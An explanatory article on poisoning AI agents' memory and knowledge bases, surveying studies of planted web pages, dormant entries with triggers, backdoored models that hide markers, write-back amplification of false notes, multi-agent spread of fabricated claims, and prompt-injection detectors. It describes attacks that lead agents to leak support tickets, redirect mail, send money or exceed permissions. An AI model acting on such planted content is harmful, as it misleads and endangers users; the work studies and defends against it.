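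AI platforms may also repeat a detailed false story despite an official denial. PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search* describes how the software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread conflicting stories about it and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost every platform used false details from other sites, even though the company's own website denied them. Ahrefs concluded that AI platforms favor the most detailed story. Roger Montti of *Search Engine Journal* disputed that interpretation. The result also calls for caution because the company didn't exist, so its website had no track record that would give the platforms a reason to prefer it.

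### Do the citations in AI answers hold up?

Audits of *citation accuracy* check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, found accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent across AI search and deep-research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher accuracy on another benchmark, ranging from 78 per cent for OpenAI's deep-research product to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also describes a 2026 test on 100 tasks drawn from real use, in which the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality.

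These audits used different questions and scoring, so the figures don't show whether citations are improving. Even at 94 per cent, about one citation in 17 doesn't support its sentence.

A claim can be false even when its citation is accurate. An answer that named Stoner as champion and cited Wikipedia would have passed such an audit, because the Wikipedia article contained the claim. The audits would also pass a note that cited an impersonated or invented laboratory. They could catch a note that misreported a real laboratory's findings, but only if it cited the laboratory's own report instead of the dealer's page.

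A citation can also be correct even if the model didn't use the document to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. A model may instead answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to match.

Wallat and colleagues tested how Command R+, a model trained to cite the documents it receives, chose its citations. When the model had cited a document for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they added just that phrase to a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when they had picked it at random, 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57 per cent when the model had marked it as relevant but never cited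 it. They infer that the model often chose citations by matching words. They tested only this model, which is now old.

An agent that worked this way might take the figure of −25 from a dealer's page but cite a genuine laboratory report on the same heat pump. A reader who glanced at the report might not notice that the figure isn't in it.

### Does a citation make a false claim easier to catch?

A forged attribution could backfire on whoever planted it. Crediting a false claim to a real laboratory gives readers a source that can refute it, which they wouldn't have if the claim were unattributed. If a dealer misreported a laboratory's findings, for example, readers could find out by checking the original report.

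But this helps only if someone opens the source. Stoner's paragraph had a visible citation from early 2025 until April 2026, and the paragraph disappeared within minutes of Stoner's confession. Few people may have read it, but evidently nobody who did followed the citation and removed the claim. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that anyone who visited the site would find it suspicious because it existed for a single post. Others doubted that people check what AI systems cite, and neither side offered data.

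Crediting the claim to the laboratory makes it more persuasive to readers who don't check the source. In a made-up example, 40 per cent of readers would believe the bare claim and 70 per cent would believe it with the laboratory's name attached. If every reader who opens the source sees through the claim, adding the name loses the forger believers only when more than three in seven readers open it, because 70 per cent of the remaining four-sevenths is 40 per cent.

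An agent could open every source itself, but checking an article costs much more than writing one. In Huang and colleagues' study, a model wrote a misleading article for an average of 1.5 US cents, and a fact-checking agent spent 17.9 cents examining it. For the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. The agent could not settle some claims credited to real institutions, because that would have taken an expert or data that isn't public.

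## Notes that do harm only when a later question calls them up

A *dormant entry* is a planted note that has no effect until a particular question, task or date brings it into use. Suppose an agent ingests a page about heat pumps that lists a forger's telephone number as the manufacturer's emergency support line. For months the agent correctly answers questions about noise, prices and frost, and nobody has a reason to check the number. When the heating fails in January and the user asks whom to call, the agent gives the forger's number.

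### What a dormant entry is not

A dormant entry is text in a store that the user can open, read and delete. It stays there even if the user switches to another model. A *backdoor*, by contrast, is a flaw that someone trains into a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that the model misbehaves when it receives a certain input. Deleting notes doesn't remove it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can plant a backdoor through poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of a model.

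Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, combined the two. They trained a model to hide markers in its otherwise normal answers and to behave harmfully when those markers reappeared in its input. An agent running on that model saved the markers along with its notes, and when it later retrieved them, they triggered the harmful behaviour. The rate of harmful answers rose from below 5 per cent to around 90 per cent. The attacker here is the company that supplies the model, and the attack does not involve web pages.

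Many memory systems find notes by similarity of meaning, as RAG does. An attacker can tune a trigger phrase so that any question containing it retrieves the planted note, but somebody then has to get that phrase into a later question. The false support number needs no trigger phrase, because an ordinary request for help retrieves it.

Dormant entries are hardest to distinguish from ordinary errors that no one has asked about yet. If an author misreads a minimum temperature from a data sheet, the false figure also does nothing until someone asks about it. The two notes can look exactly alike in the knowledge base, but only the forger chose the occasion for the note's use, perhaps picking a heating failure because people with no heating are in a hurry.

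Early research on poisoned memory assumed an attacker with more access than a web publisher has. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points out that AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the memory store. MINJA (2025) required an attacker who could talk to the agent as a user does.

### What brings an entry into use

False contact details can do harm as soon as someone asks a question on the right subject. In Forcepoint's travel scenario, as TechRadar describes it, the false statement is hidden from human visitors near the bottom of a web page. It calls a company the official provider for emergency bookings, but it is also partly an instruction, because it says that the company should always be recommended. Torres and colleagues give an example with no instruction, in which an email announces that a colleague's address has changed.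 The agent saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

Other entries do harm only after a certain date. A page might claim that the waiting time for Brantivel, the invented pesticide, will fall from 14 days to three next January. An agent that records this in spring will still give the right answer until the end of the year. An entry can also take effect when the user gives a common reply, as in Dash and colleagues' example of a trigger that activates when the user says yes. Such an entry normally has to be an instruction, since facts about pesticides don't depend on what the user types. It would also take effect soon, because people say yes in most conversations.

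Two notes that are harmless separately can do harm when an agent combines them. Suppose one page correctly reports that a weaker product, Brantivel Mini, has a waiting time of three days, and another page falsely claims that Mini is now identical to the stronger product. An agent that reads its notes on both pages may tell the user to pick tomatoes three days after spraying with the stronger product. Someone checking the notes one at a time could miss the danger, because the first is correct and the second might look like a mere mix-up over names.

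A saved procedure can contain a harmful step and still work, so each successful run makes the whole procedure look sound. *Zombie Agents* describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up troubleshooting steps on the web and keeps a short note of what worked. One page contains hidden instructions, and part of them ends up in the note. Days later the agent reuses the procedure for another user and sends parts of that user's support ticket to an outsider, though the procedure may well fix the computer problem each time.

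Plain falsehoods can do the same. If an agent saves "spray, wait three days, pick" as a procedure, the tomatoes will look just as ripe as they would have with the correct interval. By Bayes' rule, a good harvest multiplies the odds that the step is right by

P(good harvest, given a right step) / P(good harvest, given a wrong step).

If the user judges the harvest only by how the tomatoes look, these probabilities are equal and the factor is 1. Six good harvests are then no evidence that the waiting time is right, but an agent that adds "worked six times" to the note makes it look well tested.

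### False messages to an office assistant

Torres and colleagues tested an attack that uses planted messages, which they call GhostWriter. They gave each agent a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, from which it built its memory. Then they sent it one planted message, by email or calendar invite, and later made an ordinary request, such as asking it to write to a client. They ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory agents, testing each agent with four language models.

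The agents stored about 98 per cent of the planted messages, and on average about 60 per cent later changed what the agent did. Torres and colleagues call this second rate activation and define it by what happens after the agent retrieves the entry. If it excludes failed retrievals, the share of all planted messages that did harm is somewhat lower than 60 per cent. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, agents retrieved the entry about 94 per cent of the time, which would put that share at roughly 55 per cent (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60).

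The storage rate mostly reflects the fact that long-term memory agents tend to keep every interaction. An agent that saves more selectively can do far better, as OpenClaw did in MPBench. The researchers also tailored the planted messages to resemble the request they expected, so a false statement without this tailoring would probably be retrieved less often.

The study doesn't fully separate false facts from disguised orders. Each scenario had a *directive* version, which gave an order, and a *descriptive* version, which stated false facts or made polite requests. The main results come from the descriptive versions. In the published example, the message introduces an invented colleague who handles records, which is a falsehood, and asks the reader to include her in emails to a client, which is an instruction. The experiment can't show which part was needed to influence the agent.

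Still, the two versions had different effects. Descriptive messages seldom got agents to exceed their permissions, for instance by sending emails without the review the user had demanded. Torres and colleagues think the agents treated the politely worded suggestions as optional. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it flagged 85 per cent of the directive messages and only 6 per cent of the descriptive ones. A filter trained to detect prompt injections caught neither kind.

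One of the five agents, ExpeL, stores records of past attempts at a task instead of separate facts. It had the lowest activation rates, from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model, perhaps because it treats a memory as an example rather than an authority. Such records are still not safe, because ExpeL followed a standard prompt injection 92 per cent of the time, while most of the other agents almost never did.

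Torres and colleagues also propose a defence that screens entries when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. They didn't test web pages, so their rates may not apply to an agent that builds a wiki from articles.

### A trigger phrase planted in conversation

Two papers from 2026 share the name MemPoison but study different attacks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, planted entries in an assistant's memory through conversation. The attacker, who might be a member of a team that shares one assistant memory, tells the assistant something that links a harmful claim to a tuned trigger phrase. The entry has no effect until a later question contains the phrase.

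The researchers tested a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine memories and one planted entry. Across three memory systems, 77 to 95 per cent of questions containing the phrase produced the answer the attacker wanted. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) planted malicious instructions in five systems and found that the effects also depend on the design of the memory.

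Wang and colleagues then tried the attack on the Hermes agent, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running Hermes | Stored the entry | Later followed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5** | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 96% |
| **Gemini-3.1-pro** | 88% | 84% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 83% | 71% |
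| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was much less resistant when it didn't control what went into memory. In another test, where separate software stored the entries and Claude only answered questions from them, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to save than when it uses what it has saved. The two tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

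If they are right, a strong model is a useful guard when an agent writes a note, at least against content that looks harmful, such as dangerous medical advice. Neither this experiment nor GhostWriter shows how often the best models would save false content that looks harmless, such as a wrong telephone number.

### Records that are harmful only in combination

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,227 cases and tested ten models on it. In the *direct* cases, a single record is visibly harmful, such as a false announcement that a company's software has moved to the attacker's address. In the *compositional* cases, the attacker spreads the content over several records. For example, one record might mention two versions of the system, another might describe the new version as faster, and a third might give its location. In the *dormant* cases, a record becomes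 harmful only when a particular task comes up, such as an order to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outsider.

The researchers counted how often the agent's later answer or action matched the attacker's aim. They then repeated the test with a check that compares each new record with the existing memory before saving it, and with a combination of several defences:

| | No defence | Consistency check | Combined defences |
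|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| **Compositional** | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| **Dormant** | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

In tests by Gao and colleagues, a consistency check made when an entry is written cut the success of direct attacks by 89 per cent, dormant attacks by 64 per cent and compositional attacks by 56 per cent. This supports a weaker claim than the structural blind spot they describe, because the check worked against all three kinds of attack, though less well against the last two. An order to copy financial reports to a stranger looks suspicious whatever the date, and the figures combine planted instructions like this with false facts, so they don't show how well the check would catch a dormant entry that contains only a plausible falsehood.

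To find out how these records work, the researchers removed them from what the agent had retrieved and measured how much the answer changed. They call this change a record's influence, Δ. For a dormant record, they compared its influence on the task it was waiting for with its influence on an ordinary one:

activation shift = Δ(trigger) − Δ(ordinary)

Δ(trigger) averaged 0.414 and the shift averaged 0.242. If both averages cover the same cases, Δ(ordinary) averaged 0.172, so the supposedly dormant records also had some effect on ordinary tasks.

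For two records that might work together, the measure is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

where Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. Suppose the harm has size 1 and needs both records. Removing either one prevents it, so all three values are 1 and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record does its own separate harm, the effects simply add up and Ω is 0. The measured average was 0.176, which suggests that the records did partly depend on each other.

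That dependence also makes the attack less reliable. With write-time checks in place, 38.6 per cent of compositional attacks failed because the agent saved the records but didn't retrieve all of them together. When it retrieved them all together, 83.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

### Three hundred visits to a planted page

*Zombie Agents* studies the setup closest to an agent that reads the web. Its planted pages contained explicit instructions, rather than plain falsehoods, telling the agent to perform unauthorised actions during all later tasks. These instructions were meant to be always active, and the experiments measured how well they persisted more than how well they stayed dormant.

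In one test, researchers gave an agent 300 tasks that led it to planted pages, which left about 240 copies of the payload in its memory. When the agent later searched this memory of 3,000 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 of the 50 entries it retrieved were copies. Torres and colleagues object that the attack depends on an agent storing the same payload hundreds of times, and that removing duplicates from memory would stop it.

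The objection is sound for this test, because few agents would visit a planted page 300 times and the Hermes wiki can skip a page it has already saved if the text hasn't changed. But it doesn't apply to the study's other test, in which the agent kept only its most recent history. Three exposures were enough there because the planted instructions made the agent return to the page and copy the instructions again.

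The form of the memory mattered more. The attack succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but only about 3 to 15 per cent when it saved reflections or summaries of its experience. Summarising removed many of the long instructions as noise. A short false fact is more likely to survive, because it looks like the kind of information a summary is meant to keep.

### What the delay changes for a defender

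A user who tests a knowledge base after an ingest will probably miss a dormant entry. Suppose the entry affects one in 500 of the questions that the user normally asks, and the user tries out 20 of them at random. The chance that at least one of them involves the entry is

1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent.

If each question has a 1 in 500 chance of calling up the entry, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will do so is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. The test will almost certainly pass, but the entry will very probably be used later. The user could do better by choosing test questions about contacts, payments and deadlines, where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

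The delay also makes the cause harder to find. When the user asks for the support number in January, the session contains the note but not the page, which the agent read months earlier. In Gao and colleagues' dormant cases, removing the planted record corrected 92.2 per cent of the corrupted responses, but the researchers already knew which record to remove. A user would first have to find it.

By the time a question calls up the note, the page may have changed or disappeared. If a moderator has corrected the telephone number, a user who follows the link will find the right one and may conclude that the agent misread the page. The saved copy in a Hermes wiki would show which number the agent read. A memory system that keeps only its own rewritten entries has no original copy to compare with the current page.

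### Is an unused note harmless?

A note that nobody uses can't mislead anyone, and Wang and colleagues' results offer some support for ignoring dormant notes until they matter. When they planted their harmful claim without a trigger phrase, the three memory systems stored it in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts. But it was never the top search result for any test question, and it never produced the answer the attacker wanted. The questions came from standard collections and presumably had nothing to do with the claim.

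Nobody can tell in advance which notes will stay unused. A forger can choose a subject that many people eventually need, such as emergency support. The result in Wang and colleagues' test would probably have been different if someone had asked directly about the planted claim.

The objection is more useful as advice on where to spend effort. Checking every note in a large knowledge base would take more time than the notes save, but checking a telephone number before calling it takes a minute, and only the notes that someone uses need this check. Checking at the time of use works when the user can see the doubtful fact in the answer. It works less well for the false note that Brantivel and Brantivel Mini are identical, because the agent may tell the user to wait three days without mentioning the note it relied on.

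## How a false note is reused and copied

An agent may retrieve a false note, use it to answer a question and save the answer as a new page. A later page may then cite both the note and the answer, although the answer came from the note.

Suppose a wiki contains the note "wait 3 days (ministry guidance)" about Brantivel, the invented pesticide with a true waiting time of 14 days. Four ordinary requests are enough to put the wrong figure on four pages:

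| Month | What the user asks for | What the agent reads | What the agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | An ingest of a web page | The web page | A page on Brantivel |
| **May** | A spraying calendar | The Brantivel page | The calendar |
| **June** | A comparison of pesticides | The Brantivel page and the calendar | A comparison that cites both |
| **July** | A short guide for a neighbour | All three pages | A guide that cites all three |

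The agent makes no new mistakes after April. It correctly reports what the earlier pages contain, and every citation in the July guide matches the page it cites. But the guide's three citations all trace back to the April mistake, so together they provide no more evidence than one would.

### Write-back

*Write-back* means saving answers and search results in the knowledge base, and the people who build these systems recommend it. Karpathy argues that a comparison or analysis the user asked for shouldn't disappear into the chat history. Wen and Ku also have their agent save what it finds in web searches, and they call this the soul of the system. In their test, the agent chose on its own to save its first answer as a page, then used that page to answer the second question with a quarter as many tokens.

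The agent saves work largely by not going back to the sources, but rereading them might reveal an error. Under Wen and Ku's rules, the agent must consult the wiki first when its memory suggests that the wiki covers a subject. It may search the web only if the wiki has no answer. The wiki has a wrong answer about Brantivel, so the agent doesn't search. If the wiki had nothing on Brantivel, the agent would search and might find the correct 14 days.

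A commenter on Karpathy's text asked other users how they prevent hallucinations from slowly becoming "ground truth" as the agent keeps rewriting its pages. An error can also come back after someone has deleted the original note. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. If an agent follows a faulty rule in a task and records what it did, it may derive the same rule again when it later draws lessons from its records. For example, an agent whose Brantivel page was deleted could still infer a three-day wait from the spraying calendar.

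Wang and colleagues tested agents on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, with no attacker. In seven of nine comparisons, agents that retrieved stored rules along with raw records did worse on average than agents that retrieved only the records. Of the four memory designs, one that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it did best in eight of the nine comparisons. Stored rules may have hurt performance by reproducing errors, or by taking up space in the context window that raw records could have used. The direct evidence that errors were reproduced is a statistical association between earlier and later rules.

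*KEEPER* (2026) describes a related failure, *self-consistency bias*, in which wrong claims survive each time a model rewrites its memory. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes another, *memory confabulation*, in which an agent misdiagnoses its own failure, stores the diagnosis and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence.

### When the false version has more notes behind it

A contradiction check would find nothing wrong with the four Brantivel pages, because they agree. A conflict appears only when the agent ingests something like the product label, which gives 14 days. If the agent settles the conflict by counting pages, it keeps the false figure, because four sources support it and only one contradicts it.

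*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent keeps adding its answers to the store it reads from. In the main test, the store began with ten notes giving a figure for an invented company, nine of them with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight notes chosen at random, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the store. The researchers planted nothing more after the start.

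The stores rarely stayed mixed. Only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs ended with between about 31 and 51 per cent of the notes false. Depending on the model, 68 to 100 per cent of runs ended with mostly false notes. In two runs, the same model began by reading eight notes, seven of them false. The run in which it then wrote the true figure ended with 6.9 per cent of the notes false, while the run in which it wrote the false figure ended with 99.4 per cent false.

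Some simple arithmetic shows how the agent's answers change the store. Suppose the store has *n* notes, a share *f* of them false, and the agent's next answer is false with probability *g*. After the agent adds its answer, the expected share of false notes is

(nf + g) / (n + 1).

This is higher than *f* whenever *g* is. The models were also more likely to give the false answer when they had read more false notes, so *g* tends to rise as false notes accumulate. This doesn't fully explain the results, because four of the five models started with *g* below *f* and most of their runs still ended badly. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the first few answers usually determined the outcome.

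The researchers then added a check that let in a new note only if it agreed with the majority. When few of the notes were false, this helped or made no difference. When most were false, it let in the falsehood and rejected the correct figure, and the store ended up about 99 per cent false with every model.

Correct notes helped more when they were added early. Without the check, 47 per cent of runs in one comparison ended mostly false. When the researchers made 15 of the 150 added notes true, the rate fell to 20 per cent if those notes came first and 40 per cent if they came last. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a larger test.

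The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a well-run wiki, because the agent could not consult outside sources and read notes at random rather than looking for relevant ones. When the researchers had it search by meaning instead, some results changed by up to 50 percentage points. In tests with real facts, models that read only false notes repeated the falsehood less often when they knew the subject better: 41 per cent of the time for the facts they knew best, against 71 per cent for those they knew least about. Larger models were not reliably safer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store.

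Few wikis resolve conflicts by simple majority. Under the Hermes rules, the agent should compare dates and flag genuine contradictions for the user. Another commenter on Karpathy's text describes a wiki that stops ingesting when it finds a serious contradiction and waits for the user to resolve it. These rules help only if the agent recognises the conflict and doesn't treat the label as an outlier among four consistent pages.

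### One planted text in 155 sequences

The MemoryDojo benchmark tracks a single planted text through an agent's later work. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of sessions from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Of these, 93 stay within one field and 31 mix all four. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but begin with a long history of harmless conversations. Each sequence has 3 to 60 task sessions.

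In one session, usually the first, the researchers added the planted text to the output of a tool the agent had used, and they did not interfere again. All the planted texts were instructions, not plain falsehoods. The instructions were, for example, to send an email to a particular address, transfer $10 or recommend a certain hotel.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which planted content reaches later sessions. In *persistence*, the memory system retrieves an entry from the session in which the agent first read the text. In *propagation*, it retrieves an entry created or rewritten later that also contains the planted content. The Brantivel page would be an example of persistence, and the calendar and comparison would be examples of propagation.

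The researchers tested five memory systems. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna in the single-field sequences, before any tuning of the planted text:

| System and what it returns to the agent | Stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-MEM:** notes on whole sessions | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
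| **Memora:** extracted facts with linked original sessions | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| **Letta:** a block it always loads, plus search results | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| **Mem0:** extracted facts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| **Graphiti:** facts from a graph of people and things | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

"Affected" means that the agent followed the instructions in the planted text. Four systems almost always stored the text, so storage alone can't explain why they differ so much in later tasks. When the text was retrieved, the agent followed it about 23 per cent of the time in those four systems and 14 per cent in Mem0.

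The systems that return whole sessions retrieved the planted text most often. A-MEM searches notes that keep much of the original wording, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the session it came from, which may contain the planted text. Mem0 keeps only the facts it extracts, so it often dropped the instruction when it saved the session. Graphiti stores the full session too but returns only facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include it.

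Keeping a source's original wording preserves its hedges, but also anything someone planted in it. Returning the original text only when the user or agent wants to check something might reduce this exposure, but MemoryDojo did not test this.

The planted text affected more tasks in Letta than in Graphiti, but fewer sequences. When it got into Letta's permanent block, the agent saw it in every later session.

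When a system retrieved the planted content, the retrieved entries included at least one later copy in 18 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the system. In 1 to 8 per cent of cases, they included only copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries together can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

These figures may understate copying in a wiki. MemoryDojo excluded retrieved notes from the record that the agent saved after each session, so copying depended mainly on what the agent had written or done. In a wiki that saves whole answers, a false claim can be copied more directly, because the answer itself may repeat it.

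### Does a fuller memory dilute the planted text?

Most knowledge bases contain many harmless notes, which compete with a planted one for retrieval. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the agent about 50 earlier conversations, with some 500 messages in all, before the mixed tasks began. The table compares these runs with the same tasks without the history:

| System | Later tasks affected, no history | Later tasks affected, with history | Sequences affected at least once, no history | Sequences affected at least once, with history |
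|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-MEM** | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| **Memora** | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| **Letta** | 14.29% | 0% | 37.90% | 0% |
| **Mem0** | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| **Graphiti** | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |

The history reduced the effect in every system, but with Memora the agent still followed the planted text at least once in 45 per cent of sequences. A sequence had about 21 tasks after the insertion on average, so even a small chance of harm per task was repeated many times. Letta changed most, with its retrieval rate falling from 55.66 to 7.94 per cent, possibly because the existing notes affected what it promoted to its permanent block.

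Yang and colleagues don't state whether the runs in this table used the original texts or versions that a model had tuned for each memory system. They write that the mixed sequences showed lower overall effects than the single-field ones. For the share of sequences affected, this is true only when the mixed runs are compared with the tuned single-field runs, so the mixed runs and the runs with a history probably used tuned texts too. Untuned texts would presumably have had less effect.

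Dilution probably protects a wiki less well against a false fact. The earlier conversations in the test had little to do with the later tasks. Notes on films or holidays won't compete with a Brantivel note if the user asks when to pick the tomatoes. Accurate notes about Brantivel would, but a user who has them is already better protected.

### Instructions and plain falsehoods

The broad lesson about memory design should apply to falsehoods as well as instructions, because any planted claim must get through the same storage and retrieval. However, the ranking of the systems may differ. Mem0 extracts facts, so it may drop an odd instruction but keep a false detail such as "wait 3 days", which looks just like the information it was built to save. Graphiti may also return a false fact more readily than an instruction.

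It is harder to predict how often an agent would use a false fact after retrieving it. An agent may ignore a stored command to send money because the command is unrelated to its task. A false waiting time doesn't require any unusual action, so the agent lacks that reason to reject it. But in MPBench, Hermes acted on stored commands about twice as often as its behaviour reflected stored false facts, so false facts aren't always more effective than commands.

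A false fact will usually affect a narrower range of tasks than an instruction, which can apply to everything the agent does. The Brantivel note, for example, matters only for questions about Brantivel. In MemoryDojo, even instructions had less effect outside their intended field. In the mixed sequences without a history, agents obeyed them in 11 to 38 per cent of later tasks in that field, but in only 0 to 6 per cent of tasks in other fields. A false fact could therefore affect a tiny share of all tasks and still spoil nearly every answer on its own subject.

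Copies of a falsehood are also harder to notice, because they sit in a calendar or comparison that the user requested. MemoryDojo does not measure how often agents make such copies.

### Agents that read one another's work

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 540 false claims they had written about things that don't exist, from a new fitness band to the largest prime number. In each main trial, five agents discussed a claim with a sixth, the *fabricator*, which was told to promote it. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes between rounds and searched a simulated web. The fabricator and any other agent that accepted the claim also published articles there.

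When the researchers asked the models about the claims without the fabricator involved, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds with the fabricator, acceptance ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Acceptance averaged 35.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 50.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B. A less capable fabricator did worse against strong models. When the small Qwen3-8B was the fabricator in a test on 100 claims, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10 per cent.

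One GPT-5.5 trial closely resembles the write-back loop. In the first round, an agent found one article claiming that Xiaomi had released a fitness band called the Rowan, noticed that nothing independent supported the claim, and answered that it was uncertain. In the next round, its search returned three articles, one by the fabricator and two by agents that had believed the fabricator. The agent accepted the claim and published its own article. In another trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent described two articles that repeated a claim as "two independent sources", although neither had any support from outside the experiment's agents.

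The fabricator's own articles were evidently enough to produce the overall results, even without copying by honest agents. When Yu and colleagues reran the experiment on Qwen3-8B without letting honest agents publish, acceptance barely changed, falling from 84.4 to 83.1 per cent. Acceptance was 85.0 per cent when web search was the only source of information, compared with 27.5 per cent for conversation alone and 6.6 per cent for private notes alone.

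More copies still raised acceptance somewhat. Qwen3-8B accepted the claim 88.1 per cent of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98 per cent of the time when five or more were. Later copies could add little because the model usually believed the first. Copies may matter more to a cautious model that waits for a second source, as in the Rowan trial, but the researchers ran these tests only on Qwen3-8B.

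The researchers stopped the fabricator halfway through trials with two small models but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance of the false claims was still within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level. Some agents also carried the false belief into a new task. When Yu and colleagues asked for three recommendations in the relevant category, Claude Opus 5 included the non-existent item in 15.3 per cent of answers and Qwen3-32B in 75.8 per cent.

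Yu and colleagues summarise three related papers from 2026. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, by Becker and colleagues, found that agents can retain and pass on misinformation even when no participant means to deceive. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan and colleagues found that false testimony can persist among honest agents after the deceiver has left. *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, examined ideas and goals that spread between agents and can survive in local files.

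Readers have more reason to trust a shared wiki than a simulated web. In Wen and Ku's system, one specialist agent writes all the wiki pages and the others rely on them. This prevents agents from overwriting one another's work and gives the user a single place to correct an error. But if the specialist records three days for Brantivel, every agent that consults the wiki gets the same wrong answer without having read the page it came from.

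## Checking a page before its claims are recorded

Before an agent writes notes from a page, it can run filters that look only at the page's wording, refuse certain kinds of source, compare several pages on the same question, or search for evidence about each claim. The filters take the least work, and the work increases roughly in the order listed.

### Filters that look for instructions

Dash and colleagues ran four existing detectors of prompt injection on planted content from MPBench, their benchmark of attacks on lasting memory. They also counted false alarms, where a detector flagged harmless content. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning and repeated the test:

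| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PromptArmor** | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| **CommandSans** | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| **PIGuard** | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| **DataFilter** | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| **PromptArmor, adapted** | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |
| **CommandSans, retrained** | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| **PIGuard, retrained** | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |

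PromptArmor did best before retraining, probably because it uses a large language model to read the text, but it still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless content more than twice as often as planted content, so its alarms were, if anything, a sign that the content was harmless.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, which is fair for PromptArmor but less so for PIGuard and CommandSans. After retraining, PIGuard caught more than twice as many weak-signal attacks, but it also raised 16 times as many false alarms, and its overall detection rate rose only from 38.33 to 47.67 per cent. CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms than before. Still, no detector caught half of the weak-signal attacks, with or without retraining.

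False alarms matter because most pages are clean. Suppose one page in a thousand contains a weak-signal attack and PromptArmor screens 10,000 pages. It would catch about four of the ten planted pages and flag about 100 clean ones. Retrained PIGuard would catch about five and flag more than 500 clean ones. A user who must review that many clean pages will probably stop checking the alarms.

These rates may also be too high for ordinary falsehoods, because the weak-signal group included more than false facts, and many of its statements had a recognisably suspicious purpose, such as stealing passwords.

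### Why wording doesn't reveal a falsehood

A filter that reads only the sentence "Wait three days after spraying Brantivel" must return the same result whether the sentence is true or false, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested plain false statements, without instructions, triggers or tuning, in agents' lasting memory. Karunanidhi argues that better detectors won't solve the problem of false memories, because telling a false statement from a true one generally takes evidence from outside the text.

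A page's writing style is a poor substitute for such evidence. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception, and notes that language models can imitate the style of truthful writing.

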